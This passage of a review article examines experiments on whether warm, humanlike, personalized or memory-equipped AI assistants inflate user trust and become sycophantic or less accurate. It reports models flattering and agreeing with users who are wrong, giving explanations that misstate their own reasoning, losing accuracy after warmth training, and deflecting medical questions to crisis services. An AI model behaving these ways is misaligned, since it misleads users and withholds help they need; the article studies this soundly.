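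The kind of information matters too. Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising experiments, argued that tailoring to someone's age or sex shouldn't work unless the person cares about that part of their identity, and that tailoring to personality or moral values should work better. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their own result, which concerned demographic facts, doesn't show that personalization can never work. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) gives some support to the point about personality, because people rated real political ads as more persuasive when the ads matched their openness to experience. But people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their own views.

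Framing advice around a person's job or hobby has the same weakness as demographic tailoring. An accountant may not want to hear about flood barriers in terms of balance sheets. Yazan and colleagues collected hobbies partly so that the assistant would have something else to use with people who don't identify with their work.

#### Giving people their own reasons

Tailoring seems to influence decisions more when it changes the reasons people see. In *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026), 167 people predicted, with help from an AI, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date. The researchers worked out from each person's unaided answers which criteria they relied on. They then left the AI's predictions unchanged but shifted the explanations, in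 steps, from the criteria the AI had used towards the person's own.

People agreed with the AI more often about income and dating when its explanations mostly reflected their own criteria. For dating, a quarter of the full shift toward those criteria was enough to increase agreement. About reoffending, agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction still rose.

These explanations were partly false, because they presented the user's reasons as the AI's. Suppose an assistant recommends a savings account to Maria because of its interest rate but, knowing that she cares about ethics, tells her it chose the account for the bank's ethical record. She would trust the recommendation more without having better grounds to. This is closer to inflated trust than anything in the flood-budget experiment. But more agreement doesn't by itself show that people made worse decisions, since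 some of the predictions they accepted were presumably right.

When the researchers revealed the practice, participants objected to it most where the stakes were highest. 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations about reoffending, and 95.2% thought users should be told. Yang and colleagues also found that adjusted explanations reduced the differences in how easily the AI swayed people, so the technique may work even on those who usually resist advice.

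#### Talking like the user

An assistant can also imitate how a person speaks. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that used African American English or slang associated with LGBTQ+ people in the United States. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people relied less on an assistant that used their own group's way of speaking.

We would expect the opposite if familiarity simply increased trust. But the imitation may have been poor, since earlier research had found that language models have difficulty producing African American English. People may also dislike a machine claiming membership of their group, however well it speaks, or may expect a serious adviser to use standard English. Researchers could test whether poor imitation is the reason by having native speakers write some of the assistant's answers and checking whether people still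 rely on it less.

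## Does warm, humanlike phrasing make people accept wrong answers?

Unlike the flood-budget experiment, *The Decision to Verify* can show whether warmth makes people believe false claims, because half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with the wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm. People probably agreed with the right answers more often too.

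### Warm answers to hard questions

The researchers chose six factual questions that chatbots often get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer is the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito, which spreads a deadly disease but doesn't eat people. Another asked which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot answered French Guiana, which is a territory of France, not a country. Few participants could have spotted such mistakes unaided, since they rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7.

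Each of the 199 participants saw the chatbot's answer and then chose one of four options. Before choosing, they could ask the chatbot more, open a Google search with a button on the page, or visit any other website. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Yazan and colleagues report the effect of warmth in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If someone has a 40% chance of agreeing with the chatbot, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Adding 0.72 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.05, which brings them to 1.37, or a 58% chance. The same 0.72 would raise a 90% chance only to 95%, because 90% is already close to the maximum.

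The table gives the estimates for the warm chatbot compared with the neutral one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals based on the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 0.72 | 2.05 (1.08 to 3.92) | .030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 0.66 | 1.93 (0.97 to 3.84) | .057 |
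| Agreed with the chatbot, all answers | 0.47 | 1.60 (0.94 to 2.72) | .077 |
| Found the correct answer when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.35) | .347 |
| Found the correct answer, all questions | 0.18 | 1.20 (0.89 to 1.61) | .225 |

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth amplifies overreliance, and they stress that its effect was significant only for wrong answers. But the estimated effects for wrong and right answers are almost the same, and the strength of evidence is nearly equal (p = .030 for wrong answers and .057 for right ones). Showing that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong would require testing the difference between the two effects, which they don't do in any of the models they report.

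The difference is tiny (0.06 in log-odds), but the experiment measured it very imprecisely. We can express people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as the odds of agreeing with a right answer divided by the odds of agreeing with a wrong one. Warmth lowered this ratio by an estimated 6%, but if we treat the two estimates as independent, the true change could be anything from a 60% fall to more than a doubling. The most natural reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, although the data don't rule out a serious loss of discernment.

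#### Is being more agreeable harmful?

A general rise in agreement can still do harm. Suppose users of the neutral chatbot accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones (these figures are invented). With the estimates in the table, users of the warm chatbot would accept about 82% of its right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. That is 12 more of every hundred right answers, but 18 more of every hundred wrong ones. The rise is smaller for right answers because users already accept most of them, which leaves less room for an increase.

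In the experiment, however, warmth didn't detectably reduce users' accuracy even when the chatbot was wrong. That may be because each question had three wrong options, and many of the people warmth swayed might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. Across all six questions, users of the warm chatbot were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

#### Doubts about the estimates

The doubling of the odds is less certain than the p-value suggests, because the researchers adjusted for several ratings that participants gave after choosing an answer, including their confidence and how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot. The chatbot's tone could have influenced both of these ratings. If warmth made a question seem easier for the chatbot, adjusting for perceived difficulty would remove part of warmth's effect. Other adjustments might exaggerate the effect.

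The researchers also removed anyone who chose the chatbot's answer all six times and finished in under five minutes. That is a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it may also exclude those who relied on the chatbot most. If more of those people used the warm chatbot, the experiment would understate its effect.

One of the "wrong" answers is also debatable. The researchers give 2009 as the year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The researchers acknowledge that sources disagreed about this question more than any other. Someone who looked it up and accepted 2000 may have been careful but found a source that supported that date. This affects both chatbots equally, but it makes agreement a poorer measure of gullibility.

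Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, so this experiment, like the flood-budget one, compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one.

### Who checked the answers?

Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Whether people checked therefore depended much more on the person than on the question, and it didn't detectably depend on whether the chatbot was right. This divides effort poorly, because people who always check waste time on correct answers and people who never check miss the chatbot's mistakes.

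Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people visited other websites. But the estimate is imprecise because so many people were at the two extremes. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.1 to about 3, so warmth could have discouraged checking considerably.

Participants who visited more websites weren't more accurate either. The researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so a quick search could easily lead to a page that repeated the mistake. Many participants said they looked for sources that agreed with each other, which is normally good practice but fails when the chatbot and the website make the same error.

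Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when a website contradicts it and they have to choose between them. This would explain a larger effect for wrong answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that there is one. They also describe the influence as subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of the seven saw it as a reason to trust the chatbot less. One wrote that it was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The participants who didn't mention its manner may have had no reason to, because each saw only one of the two styles and couldn't compare them.

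### The cheerful financial adviser

A cheerful persona can change an assistant's advice as well as its tone. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* that people preferred an extroverted AI adviser to a conscientious one, even though the extroverted one gave them worse guidance.

Participants played investors with particular needs, such as someone who wants steady dividends from established companies. The adviser, which ran on a small version of Meta's Llama, asked about these needs and then discussed four stocks, one at a time. Participants ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match and averages 0 when people rank at random.

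Thirty-one people tried both personas. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.12 with the expert's after talking to the extroverted adviser and 0.26 after talking to the conscientious one. They were still more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the conscientious one, p = .005).

The result for trust is much weaker than the headline suggests. Among all participants, emotional trust was 5.2 for the extroverted adviser and 5.0 for the conscientious one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .60). Trust in the extroverted adviser was significantly higher only among people whose needs both advisers had mostly understood (5.2 against 4.7, p = .034). The averages in the paper imply that this group contained just 17 people, and they didn't consider the extroverted adviser any more competent.

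Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in guidance either. Rankings of only four stocks vary a lot, and with 31 people a gap between 0.12 and 0.26 could quite often arise by chance.

Even if both differences are real, friendliness may not have caused them. The researchers instructed the extroverted adviser to be outgoing and agreeable but also low in conscientiousness, so its advice may have been worse because it was told to be careless. It also used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, so people who preferred it had heard a rosier account of the same stocks. If an assistant cheerfully told Maria about an investment's past returns but left out the fees, she might like the assistant for its manner or for the good news.

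Another 29 participants compared a plain adviser with one that used what it had learned about their needs. On average, this content personalization raised the correlation with the expert from 0.11 to 0.31. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had understood the investor's needs, but it fell to −0.23, worse than random, when the adviser had misunderstood them. Participants gave the two advisers almost the same ratings for trust, competence and even understanding their needs. People who can't tell whether advice fits them have little chance of adjusting their trust to its quality, whatever the adviser's tone.

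### Warmth compared with competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. In another version, they varied cognitive empathy (grasping what the user thinks and feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling). The 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, had more than 2,000 exchanges about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and rated the chatbot after every two exchanges.

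The table shows how far ratings rose, on seven-point scales, between the minimal and maximal version of each trait.

| Trait | Trust | Human-likeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | No detectable change | +3.0 |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Affective empathy | No detectable change | +0.5 | No detectable change |

Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. The ratio depends on how incompetent the least competent chatbot was and how cold the least warm one was, so it shouldn't be applied to ordinary assistants. Still, a friendly tone clearly didn't make up for obviously poor answers.

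Raising warmth from minimal to medium produced nearly all the gain in trust, and going from medium to maximal had no detectable effect. This may be why praise and emojis do so little for trust in experiments where even the neutral assistant seems fairly friendly. A company might gain some trust by making a cold assistant polite, but no more by going further and making it gushing.

Warmth raised trust by about the same amount whether the chatbot was competent or not (p = .90 for the interaction). It also made the chatbot seem slightly more competent. These results are worrying in one respect, because friendliness can increase trust in an incompetent chatbot without making it any more competent.

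Warmth reduced frustration overall in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. They remark that friendliness without competence increased frustration, which is plausible, but they report no significant interaction between warmth and competence, so the experiment gives the idea little support.

Since affective empathy had no effect on trust, an assistant that tells Maria it feels her stress about money may seem more human to her without seeming more trustworthy. If it shows that it understands what worries her, she may trust it a little more. That extra trust could be justified, because an adviser who understands the problem is more likely to solve it.

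### A voice and the word "I"

A chatbot can also seem human without being warm. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, introduced by either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". In half of the conditions, a computer-generated voice also read the text aloud.

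People rated the answers as more accurate when they also heard them. The voice added no information, so the presentation clearly affected what they believed. But the effect was smaller for answers about medications and careers, and participants didn't say they would be less likely to check the answers with other sources. The voice also didn't change how trustworthy they found the system as a whole.

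The word "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, or even on how human the chatbot seemed. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggests an expert when the subject is medicine and a personal opinion when it is careers. They hadn't predicted these opposite effects, so their explanation still needs to be tested. Participants may also have stopped noticing the introduction after the first few of the 20 answers.

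The experiment also shows why surveys can mislead on this question. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, yet the voice made it seem more human without raising trust in it. Perhaps people who are inclined to trust technology are also inclined to see it as human, in which case making a chatbot more humanlike won't necessarily make anyone trust it more.

Reviews that combine many studies find that the link between anthropomorphism and trust varies with the setting. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao (2025), in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, found stronger effects when the machine acted as a servant than when it was a collaborator, and when people dealt with it remotely instead of on site. Both conditions usually apply to AI assistants, but the analysis also covers appearance and movement, which text chatbots don't have. Another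 meta-analysis, *Bridging the trust gap*, found that the link for chatbots was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualistic ones. Most of the experiments described above took place in Britain or the United States, so they may understate the effect elsewhere.

### Praise from a chatbot that always agrees

A warm assistant may also agree with its users, and the combination can look suspicious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied warmth and agreement separately. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot either took the participant's side or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone.

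Praise made a chatbot that took the participant's side seem less authentic. With praise, the chatbot scored 3.6 out of 7 for authenticity when it took the participant's side and 4.0 when it gave both sides. Without praise, it scored 4.1 when it took the participant's side and 3.7 when it gave both (p = .033 for the interaction). Of the people who got both praise and agreement, 26 were sceptical in their comments, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed with him in a neutral tone attributed its agreement to his own arguments, saying "I think I was making good points".

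If this is right, a plain tone could make sycophancy harder to notice. Suppose Maria tells an assistant she would rather save than pay off her credit card. She might be more suspicious of "What a brilliant plan!" than of a sober list of the advantages of saving.

Sun and Wang conclude that combining praise with agreement reduced trust. But they infer this from the fact that people who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more, which is weaker evidence than a direct difference in trust between the four chatbots. Praise by itself made people feel more as if they were dealing with someone, which seemed to increase their trust. These two effects work in opposite directions, so the net effect on trust could be small.

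The praise may also have made little impression. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for friendliness and praise, against 4.81 for the neutral one. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but judging by the standard errors they give, it could easily be due to chance.

Participants' attitudes towards self-driving cars didn't change significantly overall. In an exploratory comparison, 73% of those whose chatbot agreed with them in a neutral tone kept or strengthened their original view, compared with 68% of those whose chatbot also praised them. Each group had about 56 people, so the difference was roughly three people.

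### Why some studies find an effect and others don't

Researchers find effects more easily in ratings than in decisions. Friendliness and a voice can both raise people's opinion of an answer, but only Yazan and colleagues measured whether people accepted answers that were demonstrably wrong. Ratings are still relevant. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), an experiment with 285 American adults, trust was the strongest correlate of people's intention to rely on AI financial advice, though people may not act on their stated intentions.

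Uncertainty may explain why warmth increased agreement with factual answers but not with arguments about a flood barrier. Few people know which country has the most forest per person, so participants had to rely mostly on the chatbot and whatever they found online. The flood-budget assistant gave arguments that participants could weigh for themselves. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a friendly tone should matter more when people can't judge the content. The two experiments also differ in many other ways, including conversation length, so this comparison is only suggestive.

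In the question-answering experiment, people's opinion of the chatbot's ability predicted whether they agreed with its answers much more strongly than its tone did. When someone rated a question one standard deviation harder for the chatbot, the odds that they had agreed with its answer were about 85% lower if the answer was wrong and about 79% lower if it was right. Doubt was therefore linked to rejecting right answers almost as strongly as wrong ones. Some people probably rated a question as hard for the chatbot only after they had found a different answer.

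Stakes may also matter. Yazan and colleagues' participants earned ten pence per question, and Takayanagi and colleagues' investors had imaginary money. Su varied the stakes in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis at the University of Washington. In the study, 227 people read about a woman who asks a chatbot what to do about a security alert or about wearing a mask on the bus. The chatbot either listed the steps precisely or added sympathy and questions about her worries. Participants then said how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place.

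The supportive version raised emotional trust by about a third of a point out of seven (p = .044). When the stakes were low, people with more emotional trust were more likely to say they would follow the advice. When the stakes were high, emotional trust made no detectable difference, but trust in the chatbot's competence still did.

The supportive version also seemed to make the chatbot look slightly less competent (p = .079), which appeared to make people less willing to follow its advice when the stakes were low, so the results don't mean that sympathy made people follow low-stakes advice. Participants rated the risk only modestly higher in the high-stakes stories (6.4 out of 10) than in the low-stakes ones (5.2). Anna was in her sixties or seventies in the high-stakes stories but a college student in the low-stakes ones, so her age might account for part of the result.

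Su's findings suggest that Maria might accept a kindly assistant's choice of film more readily than its advice about her debts. But the people who read about Anna had no money of their own at stake. Someone who is frightened about money may be more careful than those readers were, or may want reassurance so badly that they believe a kind answer.

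## Do memory and warmth make the advice itself worse?

A personal touch may lead people to trust advice too much, either by raising their trust while the advice stays the same or by making the advice worse while their trust stays the same. Suppose Maria's assistant is right 80% of the time and she trusts it accordingly. If the developer makes it friendlier and its accuracy falls to 73%, she trusts it too much, although her trust hasn't changed. Experiments like *The Decision to Verify* can't detect such a drop in accuracy, because the researchers gave both groups the same answers.

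The main suspected cause of worse advice is sycophancy, a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy or good advice. Agreement isn't always sycophantic, though. If Maria says that 22% is a high interest rate, the assistant should agree.

### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, by briefly continuing their training on the new replies.

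The researchers asked the original and the warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9). The rises of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract are higher than the average for any of the four tasks.

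Some of the errors are more evasive than false. For example, the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 web page about the study quotes a warm answer that calls coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack, whereas most models will answer that coughing can't stop one.

The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
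|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several analyses. In the one used for the last row, the gap for plain questions is 6.8 points. Anger, happiness and closeness to the model didn't detectably change the gap. If the results apply to money advice, friendliness would harm the advice most when Maria is miserable about her debts and has already got something wrong.

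The warm models probably didn't learn false facts from the rewritten replies, which were supposed to keep the original content. They also did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They apparently retained the facts but used them less reliably in conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models trained on human writing may learn the two together.

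### Warmth or just more training?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the examples it uses. To rule this out as the cause of the warm models' errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, reported this check for only two models, and the published paper added GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers had to train the cold version at a lower learning rate, so each example changed the model less.

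A cold style may also improve accuracy, since a model that learns to be direct may correct people more readily. This could offset the damage from fine-tuning and make warmth look like the only cause of the lost accuracy. A better control is a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran this control on three models of about 8 billion parameters and found that it often did as much damage as the warm version. On the trivia, misconception and medical questions, accuracy fell on average by 6.3 points after training on the unaltered conversations and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. They attribute the declines to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

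This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Small models may be easier to damage, and Shi and colleagues trained theirs on nearly ten times as many conversations. Their questions on misconceptions and medicine were also multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues graded written replies. A warm model may pick the right option from a list but still give in to a user in conversation. Training a large model on the unaltered conversations and grading its written replies would help resolve the disagreement.

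#### Warmth from instructions

A system prompt can make a model warmer without extra training, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain any loss of accuracy that follows. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such prompts could also increase errors, but less consistently than fine-tuning did. The largest drops in accuracy were 14 points for one model and 12 for another, both when users stated wrong beliefs.

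Shi and colleagues, who defend warmth, found a similar loss. A prompt asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer lowered its trivia score from 73% to 62%. The scoring required matching answers, so the model may have lost some marks for chatty wording. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages produced the highest trivia score of all the prompts they tried. On a small Llama model, the always-warm prompt raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% but halved the medical reasoning score.

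Asking a model to play an agreeable character raises a similar worry to asking it to be warm, though the two aren't the same. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters and respond to opinions followed by questions like "Don't you agree?" In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed more often. Yet most models agreed less often when playing a character than when acting as an ordinary assistant. One Llama model's average agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05 out of 1. The study shows how character affects agreement more clearly than how it affects accuracy, because agreeing with an opinion isn't necessarily a mistake.

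#### Rewarding supportiveness

Sycophancy may also come from the grading that developers use in training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rules rewarded replies that "validate their views", although the request hadn't mentioned agreement. The researchers then trained a small Llama model with grades based on these rules, and trained comparison models with rules that favoured the opposite values.

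The researchers picked 20 values that they expected to encourage sycophancy. Models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when trained to show these values, compared with 36.9% for the comparison models. The gap was 6 points for supportiveness alone. When the values were chosen at random instead, wrong agreement rose for some and fell for others. The result shows that rewarding kindness can end up rewarding agreement, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

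The same study weakens the idea that human raters simply like flattery. In three large collections of human ratings, raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. Raters may therefore reward agreement for good reasons, while the model learns only that agreement is rewarded.

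#### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are old or small, but newer ones are sycophantic too. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. They were often sycophantic but rarely cold. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed more often to acknowledge feelings or views that deserved it. About half of these new failures were severe.

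On a smaller set of conversations, even an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth increased such failures in two of the four models tested. So the trade-off seems to go both ways, at least with simple instructions. An assistant told to be strictly accurate might correct Maria's arithmetic and ignore her fear.

### Does memory make a model agree more?

The information an assistant stores about a user may affect its advice as well as its greeting. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, using conversations from 38 students in the United States. Over two weeks, the students each asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini an average of about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then used a model to extract a memory profile from each student's conversations, a few thousand words at a time.

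The researchers looked at two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means protecting a user's good opinion of themselves with overly agreeable or flattering replies. Perspective sycophancy means excessively reflecting a user's point of view, for instance by explaining a tax policy from a left-wing perspective to a left-wing user.

To measure agreement sycophancy, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all ten posters to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies and matched the majority of three human judges about 82% of the time.

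The table shows how often models gave sycophantic replies without context, and how many percentage points that rate changed when they received a student's full conversations or memory profile.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
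| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45-point rise is very large, but the regression behind it let the effect vary with gender and politics. As Jain and colleagues write the equation, the changes in the table are estimates for only the eight students who were neither men nor liberals. The effect didn't differ significantly between groups, so the average for all 38 students may be similar, but it could also be noticeably smaller or larger.

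Oddly, a short profile had more effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues point out that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which may have mattered more than the information in it. Google DeepMind's trial had a similar problem. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. The increase was 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

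For perspective sycophancy, the students rated how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. The conversations made no significant difference overall. But when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations matched the student's views more closely, by about a quarter to half a point. An explanation can suit someone's politics and still be accurate, so this isn't necessarily bad advice. However, people may hear fewer objections to what they already think, even if they never told the assistant their views.

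#### The user's own profile or someone else's

Researchers can test whether the personal information itself matters by giving a model the wrong person's profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. They labelled the claims in advance, for example as false or contested, so they could count only inappropriate agreement.

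Placing the person's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.5 points. So simply adding a profile or a lot of extra text can't explain the increase.

An assistant may be more likely to accept a doubtful claim that fits the user's profile. If Maria's profile says she is careful with money, the assistant may accept her assurance that she will never miss a payment. Sometimes it would be right to, because the profile is evidence about her. But the profile is poor evidence about interest rates or investments, and a model may wrongly rely on it there as well.

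The profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, whether the stakes were medium or high. The effect shrank to about 2 to 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Personal conversations without a profile also increased inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different person.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often with the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some models hardly ever agreed inappropriately to begin with, while others did so nearly half the time. We therefore can't estimate how much memory harms the advice someone gets without knowing which assistant they use. The people and their profiles were invented, and real memories may be patchier or less relevant.

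#### Bringing up the puppy too often

Memory can also make advice worse without making it more agreeable. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalization: bringing up irrelevant details, repeating the same details in answers to different questions, and deferring to the user's beliefs and supposed memories. It has 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 users.

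Every combination of model and memory system did worse than the same model without memory, with overall scores 26% to 61% lower. These figures make memory look worse than it is. A model without memory can't mention Maria's puppy when she asks about her credit card, so it gets a nearly perfect score for relevance by default. More than half of the questions also test for repetition, and mentioning the same hobby twice might annoy a user without misleading them.

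The results on factual questions are more worrying. A language model wrote these questions, each containing a factual error related to the user's profile. Maria might say, for example, that her puppy can safely eat grapes, which are poisonous to dogs. On a scale where 100 means complete resistance to the error, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 without memory but 38 to 44 with the four memory systems. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. There were only 100 of these questions, but the drops are large and appeared in every model scored in the paper's main results.

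The memory systems also tended to retrieve something even when nothing they had stored was relevant.

### When memory and warmth improve the advice

Some questions can't be answered well without knowing the user. Hu and colleagues also ran their memory systems on an existing test of recall from long conversations. The best one, MEMOS, answered 78% of the questions correctly, as judged by a language model, but it was also among the most prone to over-personalization. A company that chose a memory system by its recall score alone could therefore get one that remembers that Maria's interest-free period ends in June but also mentions her puppy in every answer.

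Takayanagi and colleagues' personalized financial adviser guided people better on average, but not when it had misunderstood their needs. An assistant with memory may have the wrong information about someone, or it may understand them well and still defer to them too much.

Warmth can also be part of good advice. When Shi and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the warm conversations, its average score for answering mental-health questions rose from 3.5 to 4.3. Training it on the unaltered conversations instead lowered the score to 3.3. A language model gave these scores, so they may partly reflect a sympathetic style. But someone in distress may be more likely to read and use advice that acknowledges how they feel.

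Emotional messages didn't always make models less truthful either. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions and found that all six model versions they tested became more honest on one benchmark, by 5 to 24 points. But five of the six got worse at medical reasoning. One model answered 43% of the medical questions correctly without the remarks and 29% with them, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. So an assistant can fail an upset user by being too cautious as well as by being too agreeable.

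### Do users notice?

A fall in quality would do less harm if people noticed it and relied on the assistant less, but sycophancy seems to have the opposite effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted sycophantic answers more than answers that criticised them.

The researchers first tested 11 models on posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. Three experiments with 2,405 Americans in total then tested how such endorsements affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised them.

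People who received support felt more certain that they were right, by 2.1 points out of 7 in the first experiment and 1.0 in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot's ability and integrity 6 to 9% more. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

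The experiments had no neutral reply, because people tended to take neutral replies as support. Some of the difference in trust may come from people distrusting a critic, and that distrust would affect accurate advice just as much. The live conversations also had no outside verdict on who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have had good reason to feel surer of themselves. The imagined disputes are better evidence of misplaced trust, if the Reddit users judged them fairly.

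#### Support without warmth

The first of the three experiments, with 804 participants, varied tone separately from content. Half of the supportive replies and half of the critical ones were warm and humanlike, and the rest were neutral and machinelike. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A neutral reply telling Maria that she had treated her sister fairly would be about as convincing as a warm one.

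Tone did affect trust in one respect, as support raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm. If the coefficients follow the usual coding, support raised this kind of trust by about 0.6 points when the tone was neutral and hardly at all when it was warm. The interaction is only just significant, but it fits Sun and Wang's result for praise combined with agreement. Warmth training could therefore make sycophancy more common but slightly easier to recognise.

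In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the supportive reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted it less, but it changed their judgment about as much.

#### The GPT-4o rollback

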